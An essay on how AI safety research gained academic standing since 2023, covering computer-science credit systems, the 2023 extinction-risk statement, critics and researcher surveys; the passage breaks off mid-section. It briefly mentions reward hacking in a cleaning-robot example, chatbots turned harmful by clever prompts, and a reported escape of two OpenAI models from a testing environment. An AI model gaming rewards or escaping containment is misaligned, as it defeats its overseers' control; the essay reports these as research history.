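# The academic standing of AI safety research since 2023

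## How academic standing works, and where AI safety stood before 2023

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from a system acting against its developers' intentions. Much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some study failures of present systems, such as a chatbot that explains how to make a poison when someone phrases the request cleverly. Others fear that a future system more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. Until 2023, most academics in machine learning, the part of computer science that builds systems that learn from data, considered this fear fringe.

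In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three deep learning pioneers who had shared computing's Turing Award, publicly endorsed the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Hundreds of others joined them in signing a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released that May, and governments took up the subject. It is harder to tell whether this raised the field's academic standing, meaning how far peers, hiring committees and funders count work in it to a researcher's credit, because a professor gives up very little by signing a statement. The answer depends on how computer scientists earn credit and how much of it safety researchers already had.

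### Where the field begins and ends

AI safety has no settled definition. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest one, on which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. That definition includes research on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, which most people who do it call AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that safety researchers often use the term differently. Many reserve it for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also takes a broad view, treating alignment as the core of the field but not the whole of it.

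Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the border of a discipline affects what its members have to read, who works with whom, and which people the public treats as experts. It also affects any attempt to measure the field, because a count of "AI safety papers" is hard to interpret without knowing whose definition the counter used.

The technical work is less exotic than the fears behind some of it. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it turns an input into an output. Red-teamers pose as malicious users and try to make a model misbehave. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people could supervise a system that has more knowledge than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a human judges who won, on the theory that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer alone.

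### How computer scientists earn credit

In most sciences a researcher's record is mainly a list of journal articles, but computer scientists prefer conferences. The Computing Research Association's August 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, attributed this preference to faster publication (about seven months, compared with one to two years for journals) and more reviewers (four or five, compared with two or three). The association's current guidance, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), ranks competitive conferences equal to or above journals and mentions acceptance rates under 20%. Under Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, for example, the computer scientists give this guidance to the college's tenure committee so that colleagues from other disciplines will know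 how to read a candidate's publication list.

The most important general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Researchers earn credit mainly for main-track papers, which are full papers that have passed a conference's peer review. Workshop papers, preprints and forum posts count for much less, and early writers on alignment published much of their work in those forms. Around 2022, a doctoral student at a top American department typically led about two main-track papers at major conferences in five or six years. Students who later became professors at such departments usually had eight or more.

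Papers bring citations, grants and students, which help to produce more papers. Amato and colleagues warn against comparing citation counts across areas, because a doctorate yields two or three papers in total in some subfields and several a year in others. Grants matter partly because they pay for students. A typical computer science grant from the US National Science Foundation was very roughly half a million dollars in 2022, and a doctoral student cost around $100,000 a year, so one grant paid for about one student's degree. Students mostly work on whatever their adviser has a grant for.

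When a university considers someone for tenure, a permanent post that it usually grants after about six years, it asks established people in the candidate's area for letters assessing the impact of the candidate's work. The Computing Research Association called these letters the primary direct means of assessing impact, and described publication in a selective venue as only an indirect sign. Letter writers connect an idea to the benefits people claim for it and judge how large those benefits are, which collaborators, competitors and users of the work can all do. Some universities wanted letters only from the most eminent people, and some refused writers without an academic post. The association objected to both practices. Refusing writers from outside academia would hurt a field whose experienced people work largely in companies and nonprofits.

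The memo also quotes the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who observed that anyone can make something new in a field that builds its own objects of study, so a researcher has to show that the new thing is better. In machine learning that usually means a higher score on a benchmark, a standard test that lets everyone compare methods. Safety research is hard to judge this way because its aim, in the words of *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is "preventive", and researchers can't report a catastrophe that didn't happen as a benchmark result. The same paper argues that the ordinary incentives of AI research, novelty and quick publication, reward improvement in the average case and undervalue rare extreme risks.

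### Why a small field stays small

A student in 2015 who wanted to write a thesis on how to build an AI system that won't resist being switched off would have struggled to find a supervisor, because hardly any professors worked on the problem or had grants for it. Her papers would have gone to reviewers who had never thought about the question and might have doubted that it was a real one. A topic with few sympathetic reviewers starts at a disadvantage, and luck already plays a large part in reviewing. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS gave the same tenth of the submissions to two separate halves of their review committee, and each half rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted.

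Suppose she still gets a junior post. Six years later, the university needs letters from senior people who can judge her contribution, and there are perhaps a handful in the world. A prudent student can foresee this and picks computer vision instead, so the field gains no new senior member and the next student faces the same odds.

This process can hold back a field even if its problem is important and its ideas are good. It had held back deep learning for years, and only a handful of research groups worked on deep learning around 2012. That changed because Hinton's group in Toronto won the main image-recognition competition that year by a wide margin, showing that its method was better by a measure everyone accepted. Alignment researchers had no such result. Their field could still grow if established researchers moved into it, if someone funded posts, or if the work proved useful for something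 the rest of machine learning already wanted. Before 2023, it grew mostly because the work was useful in this way.

### "Superintelligence" and Stuart Russell

David Krueger has given the fullest first-hand account of what machine-learning researchers thought of AI safety. He began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013 and later became a professor. He has a stake in the debate. He says he was the second person to enter AI largely out of worry about human extinction, he has argued with colleagues about it for more than a decade, and he initiated the extinction-risk statement. He is also recalling private conversations, some of them more than ten years old.

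Krueger arrived in Montreal expecting that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to machines replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. He found that they mostly hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after AI surpassed people, Krueger said it would eat the earth, and the others at the table looked at him as though he were mad.

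In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people and then wipe them out. The book sold well and was popular with the press. According to Krueger, almost all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation, and many dismissed the book as "philosophy". Bengio, who was one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger on Radio-Canada and posted the interview to his research group's mailing list. Krueger replied, and the thread ran to 66 messages, 21 of them from him and 11 from Bengio. Krueger thinks that researchers engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. They thought the idea was wrong, but a thread in which a master's student and the head of the lab trade dozens of messages doesn't suggest that anyone had forbidden the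 topic.

People could discount Bostrom as an outsider, but not Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence with Peter Norvig. TIME reported that 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries use the textbook. Russell began to speak publicly about the danger in 2013, on a panel at a major AI conference before Bostrom's book came out, and published an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in April 2014. According to Open Philanthropy's notes from a conversation that February, he said earlier workshops on human-level AI had focused on whether people could build it, with little attention to how widely the consequences might vary.

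Krueger thought Russell's advocacy ought to have ended the claim that no serious person was worried, but it didn't among the deep-learning researchers he knew. They dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI") man, a member of the school that tried to build intelligence from hand-written rules and search and that machine learning had been displacing since the 1990s. Standing doesn't transfer well even within one discipline. Russell had as much of it as anyone in AI, but he had earned it before deep learning took over, and the researchers leading that change didn't feel bound by his opinion. They did respect the opinions of Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the third Turing laureate, and all three played the danger down.

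Krueger suspects they did so because they had been underdogs for so long that they didn't want to hear, just as their method began to work, that its success might be a problem. Bengio has since explained in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that before 2023, human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, the systems in his lab were too incompetent to feel threatening, and it looked hard to design safeguards for machines of an unknown kind. These arguments weren't silly in 2014. But Bengio also partly supports Krueger's suspicion, describing how painful it is for scientists to consider that their life's work might do great harm, and how readily they look for reassurance.

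### Polite indifference after 2016

A paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* changed the tone in 2016. As *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) tells the history, it took the worries of Bostrom and of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and turned them into five technical problems. A cleaning robot, the paper's running example, makes them easy to picture:

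- It might knock over a vase because going around would be slower (negative side effects).
- It might cover up a mess so that it no longer registers any mess to clean (reward hacking).
- Its owner can't check every decision it makes (scalable oversight).
- It shouldn't learn about electrical sockets by trying a wet mop on one (safe exploration).
- What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

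A researcher could work on any of these without holding a view on human extinction. In the same year, a top machine-learning conference hosted its first workshop on AI safety. Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI also dates a shift to 2016 in his talk *AGI Safety*, saying that leading AI companies started safety or alignment teams and machine-learning academics began to pay more attention. Gleave works on safety himself, so he is sympathetic to the field, but the workshop and the teams are publicly documented.

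Krueger found the new respectability almost stranger than mockery in person. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that was cool, and that they worked on computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried too, they usually said they hadn't given it much thought. He felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult, kindly but as if they wanted to get away. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (jbkjr, 2018) quotes second-hand a press report that called the case for worrying about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

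Krueger remembers that by then Bengio had softened, and thought the concern was valid and a few people should probably work on it, but that other problems were more pressing. Bengio recalls in his essay that he read Russell's 2019 book on the subject before publication, followed its arguments intellectually and carried on as before. He thought it "a good thing that some people studied AI safety" and was content to leave them to it. The two accounts match closely, though they aren't wholly independent, as Bengio thanks Krueger at the end of the essay. Such tolerance does little for a field's academic standing, because if professors merely don't object to a subject, students still have nobody to supervise a thesis on it.

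### Alignment becomes useful

Language models gave developers a commercial reason to work on alignment, which earlier arguments had not done. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. It could do a surprising range of things, but getting it to do them took skill, because a system trained to continue text has no particular tendency to follow instructions. The gap between what the model could do and what it did when asked was an alignment problem, and closing it was worth a lot of money. The best-known method relies on people being able to judge an answer more easily than they can write one. Developers collect human judgments of which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model.

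Krueger says interest in this kind of "pragmatic" safety research surged from 2020. At first, students wanted to work on alignment but their professors told them it was a waste of time, a conversation he says he had half a dozen times at every conference he attended. He had seen the same thing happen in the early days of deep learning. Within a few years, he says, the field took it for granted that alignment was a core technical problem, but held that it had nothing to do with extinction.

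He had mixed feelings about this success. He had done early work on the same family of methods, but he thought they made models more useful without giving anyone good reason to trust them. Research on getting a model to do what people want was also becoming hard to distinguish from research on making models more capable. Older, more philosophical safety research did not benefit from the boom. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025.

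Krueger calls the version of safety that entered mainstream machine learning "sanitized", and says that people in the field had to present it that way. Dan Hendrycks, one of the people who did so, has confirmed this. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a research programme of four parts: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering models (which it calls "alignment"), and reducing hazards in deployment. The paper was written by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, and its abstract justifies the programme by the growing size of models and their use in high-stakes settings. Hendrycks, who would later publish the extinction-risk statement as head of the Center for AI Safety, afterwards explained that they had written for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". He then covered many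 of the same problems again for readers who would be receptive to that discussion.

Hendrycks chose this approach because he wanted more than a third of the machine-learning community to work on safety, and he argued that research agendas concerned only with human-level AI would never attract that many people. He thought it better to begin with risks the community already accepted and build from there. This was a shrewd way around the loop, because it gave students problems with metrics, which reviewers could assess and supervisors could fund. But it also meant that readers could no longer tell from a paper on robustness or alignment whether its author was worried about extinction or had simply found a good research problem.

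### Had opinion moved before 2023?

Krueger also says that from 2021, and more so in 2022, professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had came to him with serious fears about human extinction and asked what they should do. Not everyone was worried, he adds, but the sceptics had become discouraged. The subject was still taboo, so people who were worried would drop hints to see how the other person reacted. If he is right, the public statements of 2023 partly revealed a change of mind that had already happened.

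The best support for him comes from Samuel Bowman, a professor and language researcher at New York University. In 2022 Bowman founded an Alignment Research Group there, which he led until 2024, and about a dozen researchers joined at the start. He wrote openly in the announcement that language models might bring catastrophe, so it was possible to voice this concern in a tenure-track career in 2022. But he also felt the need to assure readers that this wasn't really about effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that many academics associated with such fears, or about colonising Mars.

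Other evidence from the same year points the other way. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, while 76% had heard of AI safety, and they disagreed about whether the basic argument that AI could be dangerous was sound. Usually fewer than 5% of the people Gates wrote to agreed to talk, so the sample leans towards sociable people, but the invitation didn't mention safety and so shouldn't have especially attracted people who already accepted the argument. These results suggest that the field as a whole had not yet accepted alignment as a problem, even if some researchers knew it under another description. Hendrycks, writing that spring, still called "safety" and "value alignment" toxic words among machine-learning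 researchers, though he thought "safety" was becoming more normal because it was associated with respectable topics such as robustness.

Krueger (2023) sounded less sure in April 2023, when he asked in *Facing ai extinction* why so many AI researchers still dismissed the danger. The two statements can both be true, because he was by then well known for his views, and frightened colleagues had more reason to seek him out than unworried ones did. What he saw was probably real but came from a small, unusual part of the field, and the taboo he describes would have kept everyone, including him, from knowing how many researchers were worried. Bengio was still discussing taboos among AI researchers that October, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023).

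By his own account, Bengio changed his mind only over the winter and spring of 2023, because of ChatGPT. When OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, as many of his colleagues did. Within a month or two he was impressed, and his estimate of the time left until human-level AI fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. After that he signed the pause letter, which called in March 2023 for a halt to training the most powerful models. Other researchers could also use ChatGPT that winter, so it is hard to separate the effect of what famous colleagues said in 2023 from the effect of trying the chatbot themselves.

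## The 2023 statements and what they made sayable

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the pause letter in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later, Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, described it as the letter from Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and "a bunch of other tech luminaries". More than 30,000 people eventually signed, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), but a total that size is poor evidence about academics.

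Bengio's signature was better evidence. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes him saying on 5 April that an "unexpected acceleration" in AI had changed his opinion, and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier.

The demand for a pause was new even for many people who already worked on safety. Häggström, a mathematician who sides with the safety camp, recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that they had treated talk of slowing AI down as more or less taboo, for fear of looking like Luddites, until a few essays began discussing it openly in 2022. Outside that camp, the subject could still be met with laughter. Krueger described in April how the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth.

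Hinton left Google at the start of May, saying that he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He gave a talk in Cambridge that month. As Bengio summarises it, the main argument was that a machine built on the same principles as human intelligence, and no cleverer than a person, would still surpass people because digital computers calculate exactly and can share what they have learned at enormous speed. People have to share knowledge by talking, and speech carries about 39 bits a second. A thousand copies of one model could each study a different subject and then pool the results.

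Neither Hinton nor Bengio put his career at risk by speaking. Hinton was 75 and an emeritus professor at Toronto. Bengio had tenure, a large institute and more citations than almost any other computer scientist. Their warnings are good evidence of what they believed, since they had no obvious reason to pretend, but only weak evidence that an untenured researcher could safely say the same.

### Twenty-two words

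The Center for AI Safety released the extinction-risk statement on 30 May 2023. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Krueger has said the idea was his, both to a Canadian parliamentary committee and, in 2026, to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*.

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the organisers first showed the one-sentence statement to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and that it then spread to the big AI companies, where employees added their names. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he had kept it short so that people who disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy could all sign. He didn't want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic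 all signed it, whereas few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter, which made a specific demand.

The Center for AI Safety wrote on the page for its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously.

### Who signed

More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, and the total later passed 500. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff checked every signer by email or through personal contact. The press release highlights signers who wrote standard textbooks: Russell and Norvig on artificial intelligence, Bengio and Ian Goodfellow on deep learning, and Andrew Barto on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It also notes that nobody in Meta's leadership had signed.

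Newspapers mostly reported the statement as a warning from industry because of the names at the top of the list. Of the 50 names the Center for AI Safety displays first, 23 belong to people at universities and 21 to people at companies. The academics' lead grows further down the list. Among the first 266 names, about 77 of the signers the Center labels "AI Scientist" rather than "Other Notable Figure" worked at universities and about 46 at companies. These numbers are approximate, partly because some signers are listed under both, such as Samuel Bowman (New York University and Anthropic) and Elad Hazan (Princeton and Google DeepMind).

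Some of the academics who signed, such as Russell and Krueger, had worked on safety for years, so their signatures were unsurprising. Others had made their names elsewhere in AI, including Barto, Philip Torr in computer vision, Frank Hutter in automated machine learning, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz in learning theory. The other notable figures ranged from a former president of Estonia to the musician Grimes, and their signatures matter little for the field's standing among computer scientists.

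About twenty of the AI scientists in those first 266 names were assistant professors, and most of them can't have had tenure. A researcher who feared for her career would be unlikely to have publicly signed a statement about human extinction, so by May 2023 at least some junior faculty at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and MIT thought signing was safe. A few of the twenty had already revealed their concern by working on safety, but most hadn't.

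The names also come in clusters. At least ten of the AI scientists were at the University of Toronto, in Hinton's old department and neighbouring ones, and five of those ten were assistant professors. Junior researchers may find it easier to sign when senior colleagues have signed, or someone at Toronto may have emailed colleagues about the statement. Duke University supplied at least five names, including a physicist and a biomedical engineer, and that mix of fields seems to fit the email explanation better.

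### How a list of names could change what people say

The Center's phrase "common knowledge" has a technical meaning, and the case for publishing a list depends on it. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may hear almost nobody in her department mention it and conclude that almost nobody shares the worry. She keeps quiet because she expects people to think her odd if she speaks up. Several of her colleagues may be doing the same, each taking her silence as evidence that they are alone. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

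A confidential survey could correct her estimate, but her career depends on reviewers, hiring committees and the people who write tenure letters, so she also needs to know that they have seen the results. They may hesitate to defend her unless they know that their own colleagues have seen them too. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A list of famous names on the front page of a newspaper comes close to creating common knowledge, unlike a survey result in somebody's inbox.

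In an example with invented numbers, 40 of the 100 researchers in a community are privately worried. Five of them will speak regardless of what others do. Ten will speak once they see at least 10 other people doing so, ten more once they see 20, and the last fifteen once they see 30. Without a public statement, only the first five speak, which is too few to prompt anyone else, so the number stays at five indefinitely. Then ten respected researchers from outside the community sign a public statement.

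| Stage | People visibly worried | Who speaks up next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the list | 5 | Nobody |
| The list appears | 15 | The ten who were waiting for 10 |
| Second wave | 25 | The ten who were waiting for 20 |
| Third wave | 35 | The fifteen who were waiting for 30 |
| End | 50 | Nobody is left |

All 40 worried researchers are now talking, and none has changed their mind. A journalist who counted the voices before and after would wrongly report that opinion in the community had swung from 5% to 40%. The outcome is also sensitive to small changes. If only four outsiders had signed, the count would have stopped at nine.

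Hendrycks thought the real community was like this. He told Roose that even people in AI believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many would admit to concern in private. Krueger said in parliamentary testimony that researchers feared for their careers if they raised extinction. A worried person quoted in the Wall Street Journal, and again in *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, said that people who spoke up could expect mockery and that "it will affect your job prospects". The three agree, but they all describe the taboo from the side of those it hurt, and none of them says how many people stayed silent. Hendrycks and Krueger also had an interest in the statement's success. The mechanism is plausible, and the assistant professors' signatures fit it, though ChatGPT alone might also explain them.

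### What had held Bengio back

The mechanism doesn't fit Bengio's case, because it depends on people hiding a concern, and by his own account he had none to hide. His essay, published after the statement, describes a different obstacle, which a list of signatories could not have removed as easily.

He had done AI research since 1986 and thought of it as pure science. When deep learning became an industry, he turned to its social effects, mainly the good it could do in medicine and against climate change. He worried about discrimination and autonomous weapons, and expected regulation to deal with both. He writes that it "never even crossed my mind" that some knowledge might be dangerous, or that some code shouldn't be in everybody's hands. He says that even after reading Russell's book, he went on "somehow looking the other way".

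Accepting the argument about extinction would also have meant facing the painful thought that his own work was part of the danger. He had spent more than two years on a method for giving neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning they lacked. By early 2023 he could therefore see a route from ChatGPT to human-level AI, and he was working on it himself.

He was next moved by how easily a malicious user could turn a harmless chatbot into a harmful one, with a little extra training or only a clever prompt. Hobbyists had already built language models into programs that pursued goals on the internet by themselves. He started reading the safety literature and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also mentions his 20-month-old grandchild.

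Bengio wrote this account just after changing sides in public, and people who do that tend to remember their old views as blindness. He seems aware of this, and warns readers that his own thinking is probably still biased and that neither camp should be so certain. But if he is even roughly right, researchers were silent before 2023 for at least two reasons. Some were worried and afraid to say so, while others had never let themselves think the argument through. Bengio's signature may have affected the second group differently, by showing that a person could accept the argument and remain a respected scientist.

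### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Researchers in AI ethics objected within hours. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared the signers to the villains in Scooby-Doo, who dress up as monsters to scare people away from what they are really doing. Goudarzi (2023) quoted her that day in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She accused them of data theft, wasting energy and spreading bias, among other things, and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* added exploited labour. In June a Nature editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

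*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* traces the anger to grievances on both sides. People who had spent their careers documenting algorithmic harm had struggled to get attention or money. Some had been fired for raising the issue by companies that were now investing heavily in alignment. Safety researchers complained that ethicists answered arguments about uncontrollable AI with insults. Häggström looked for symmetry in the quarrel, but reports that safety researchers hardly ever ask ethicists to stop working or talking, while calls to leave the limelight come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He is on the safety side himself, however, and a group that is getting more press coverage has little reason to ask the other to be quiet.

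The objection assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed, so that every article about extinction replaces one about discrimination. Häggström points out that alarm about extinction could instead make people take AI's dangers in general more seriously, and that some of the extra interest would reach the ethicists. He cites a study by Erich Grunewald, who tracked several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics through 2023 and found that they rose substantially after the open letters. He also cites an experiment by Daniel Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics.

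Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later ran the best test of whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments in which people saw different accounts of AI's risks. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to the University of Zurich, where both authors work. Participants who read dramatic warnings about the end of humanity stayed just as concerned about harms AI was already causing.

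So talk of extinction does not seem to make the public forget about bias. But academics also have reason to care about posts and grants, which are limited. A department that hires one person in "responsible AI" this year cannot hire both a safety researcher and an ethicist, and a grant programme has only so much money. None of these studies measured whether safety researchers took posts or grants that ethicists would otherwise have had.

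A second complaint often accompanies the first. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that most signers probably thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need an unforeseeable scientific advance, and that, if so, more urgent risks deserved more weight. This argument depends on timing, and it has weakened since it was made. When Häggström wrote in June 2024, estimates at the leading companies had already shrunk from decades to less than ten years.

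### Interested parties

The executives' signatures bothered people who had no objection to Hinton's. An essay in Undark asked why the people building AI were the ones raising the alarm, and answered that it costs a company much less to warn about a hypothetical threat than to fix the harm its products do now. Talk of extinction can also help business by making the product sound immensely powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and by giving companies a say in the rules. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Sam Altman, who was touring the world asking for regulation, had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over regulation the EU had proposed.

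Andrew Ng had once compared the fear that AI could cause human extinction to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were lying about this danger, and that they hoped to frighten governments into rules that would burden their open-source competitors.

Commercial interest is a reasonable ground for ignoring Altman's signature but a poor one for ignoring the whole list, since most of the AI scientists near the top worked at universities and Hinton had left Google before signing. Commercial interest could also give companies a reason not to sign. Meta gave its models away and stood to lose the most from strict rules, and its leaders didn't sign. Some of the professors had company money, as their double affiliations show, but it is hard to see what an assistant professor in Wisconsin would gain from a licensing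 scheme for OpenAI.

The suspicion could do damage even where it was unfair. In the invented community of 100, if readers write off six of the ten outside signers as people with something to sell, four credible names remain, the count stops at nine and nobody else speaks. Recruiting the chief executives got the Center front-page coverage, but it may have made the list less persuasive to the sceptical academics it was meant to reassure.

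The executives didn't act as if they believed it, either. Häggström, who agrees with them about the risk, says that the heads of the three labs paid "at least lip service" to safety by signing and then raced on. Their conduct shows that a signature from someone in their position predicts very little about what they will do next. It doesn't prove they were insincere, because a person can believe a race is dangerous and still run in it for fear of who would win otherwise.

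### The man who signed and regretted it

Two days after the statement's release, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not hold the view newspapers said he had signed. He had read the sentence as a comparison, grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as risks "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he thought that asking the world to spend as much effort on AI as on pandemics was "a really low bar". He did not think AI would cause human extinction. He admitted that he should have paid attention to that word and should learn not to sign group statements.

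Schneier is one of several hundred signers, and no one else of his prominence seems to have recanted. But he isn't a careless reader, and if he could misread a 22-word sentence, others may have too. The statement's brevity let people with different views sign it, but it also makes it impossible to tell which view any of them held. A signer might have thought extinction was likely, or that it had a 1% chance, or merely that AI deserved a bigger budget. Signers didn't have to promise money or change their research or teaching.

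The usual reply is that signing was the risky part for people under a taboo. This is fair for the assistant professors, but it hardly applies to an emeritus professor. It also applied less to each person who signed after the first hundred, because the growing list made signing less risky, as it was meant to.

### The people who said no

LeCun, the third Turing laureate and then Meta's chief AI scientist, didn't sign. At the Munk Debates in Toronto in June 2023, he argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark alongside Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who called the danger "just science fiction". Häggström found this pairing awkward, because LeCun feared that regulation would hold AI back, while Mitchell was worried about what AI was already doing. In October 2025, in The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, LeCun was still calling talk of existential risk ridiculous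 and predicting that AI would amplify human intelligence and bring a new era of prosperity.

Some of the dissent came from Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Three of its professors, Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in Noema with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They argued that a rogue AI would run into physical limits long before it could kill everyone, and that researchers could address the problem at several points along the way by working on current harms. In their view, reducing the risk of extinction doesn't require making it a global priority.

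The dissenters matter for the field's standing because hiring committees don't simply adopt the majority view among Turing laureates. After May 2023, a candidate who worried about extinction could cite Hinton and Bengio, but a committee member who dismissed the risk could cite LeCun. The candidate's subject was still controversial, though this was a big improvement on 2014, when all three had played down the danger.

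### Renewing the signal

In October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for research from the 1980s that laid the foundations of neural networks. The prize did not recognise AI safety work, but Hinton used the attention to repeat his warnings, and it became even harder to dismiss them as the opinions of an eccentric.

The next large statement, from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, went much further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with tens of thousands of others, but the three chief executives who had signed in 2023 did not. People could still sign without giving anything up, but this statement was clearly about more than budgets.

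The logic of common knowledge suggests that such repeats have less effect. Everybody in machine learning had known since 2023 where Hinton and Bengio stood, so they could learn very little from a second list headed by the same names. Something similar seems to be true of the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, while people grow more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

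New signatories are more informative than repeat ones. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they wrote after two OpenAI models had apparently escaped from a closed testing environment. They were asking for limits on their own employers, which answers part of the complaint about interested parties, but they were not academics.

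Hinton and Bengio both gave interviews for an article in MIT Technology Review at the end of 2025, when politicians had grown less receptive. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes them and 18 others as still deeply committed. Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report and has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build safer systems. Krueger told Mattila in 2026 that he had hoped his sentence would get more of a reaction from governments, and that he thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the current course.

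## What machine-learning researchers said before and after

Signatures come only from people who chose to sign, so they can't show what the rest of the field believed. The best evidence on that is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that asks published AI researchers about the future of AI. It ran them in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. The 2022 round closed about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 round opened a little over four months after the extinction-risk statement. Most of the questions stayed the same, so these two rounds allow a before-and-after comparison.

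Comparing what researchers said before and after the statements doesn't isolate the statements' effect, because ChatGPT, GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and the first moves towards regulation all came in the same fourteen months.

### How the surveys worked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey that tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at any of six leading venues. The team found about 20,000 email addresses and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took around 16 minutes. They got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the people they reached. Their 2022 survey got 738 responses, a rate of 17%, but invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added ICLR, two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal.

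In 2023, authors from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, so the wider sample is unlikely to have distorted the comparison. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so each question received far fewer answers than there were respondents.

### Most of the change came before 2023

One question was how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it did at the time. The definition covered any research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, with examples from interpretability to long-term existential risk, so a respondent who had never worried about extinction could still want more of it.

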